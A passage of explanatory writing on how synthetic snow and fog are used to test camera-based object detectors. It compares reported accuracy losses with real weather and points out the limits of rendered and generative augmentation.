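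Von Bernuth and colleagues applied 69 combinations of snow and fog to 468 KITTI images and ran a detector called RRC, which ranked seventh on KITTI's benchmark at the time. Its average precision fell from 70.5% to 3.7%, a relative loss of 94.8%. They attribute most of this loss to fog and do not give a separate figure for snow in their text.

None of these scores comes from real weather. Von Bernuth and colleagues photographed a road in real snow, but they compared those photographs with rendered ones only by eye. They adjusted the flakes' size and speed by hand until the two looked alike. They could not make the same comparison for fog because the lighting and white balance of their clear and foggy photographs never matched.

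Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) write in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* that the earlier paper's synthetic weather degraded detection in a way similar to real conditions, but the earlier paper contains no such result. A loss of 94.8% could be far too high or about right for fog and snow of that strength, and nothing in the earlier paper shows which.

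Ruck and colleagues also judge appearance. They used six methods to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear images from ACDC, and three AI models voted on whether each result was convincing. The models accepted images from the best generative method about 3.6 times as often as images from the best rule-based one. For snow, they checked for either falling or accumulated snow, so an image could pass with flakes over a bare summer street or with white pavements and no falling snow. These two kinds of image may cause quite different errors in a detector.

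Camera tests should also treat lying snow separately. *CF-YOLO* (2022) introduced 2,100 real snowy photographs, graded into four levels by how much of the objects the snow covers, because detectors perform differently as the cover increases. Snow that makes a dark car easier for a LiDAR to find may make it harder for a camera, by hiding its colour, windows and lights against a white street. Neither von Bernuth and colleagues' renderer nor Common Corruptions can test for this, because their snow doesn't settle on anything. The correlation of 0.867 between scores in Common Corruptions' snow and in ACDC's real snow measures only how similarly the two rank segmentation models.
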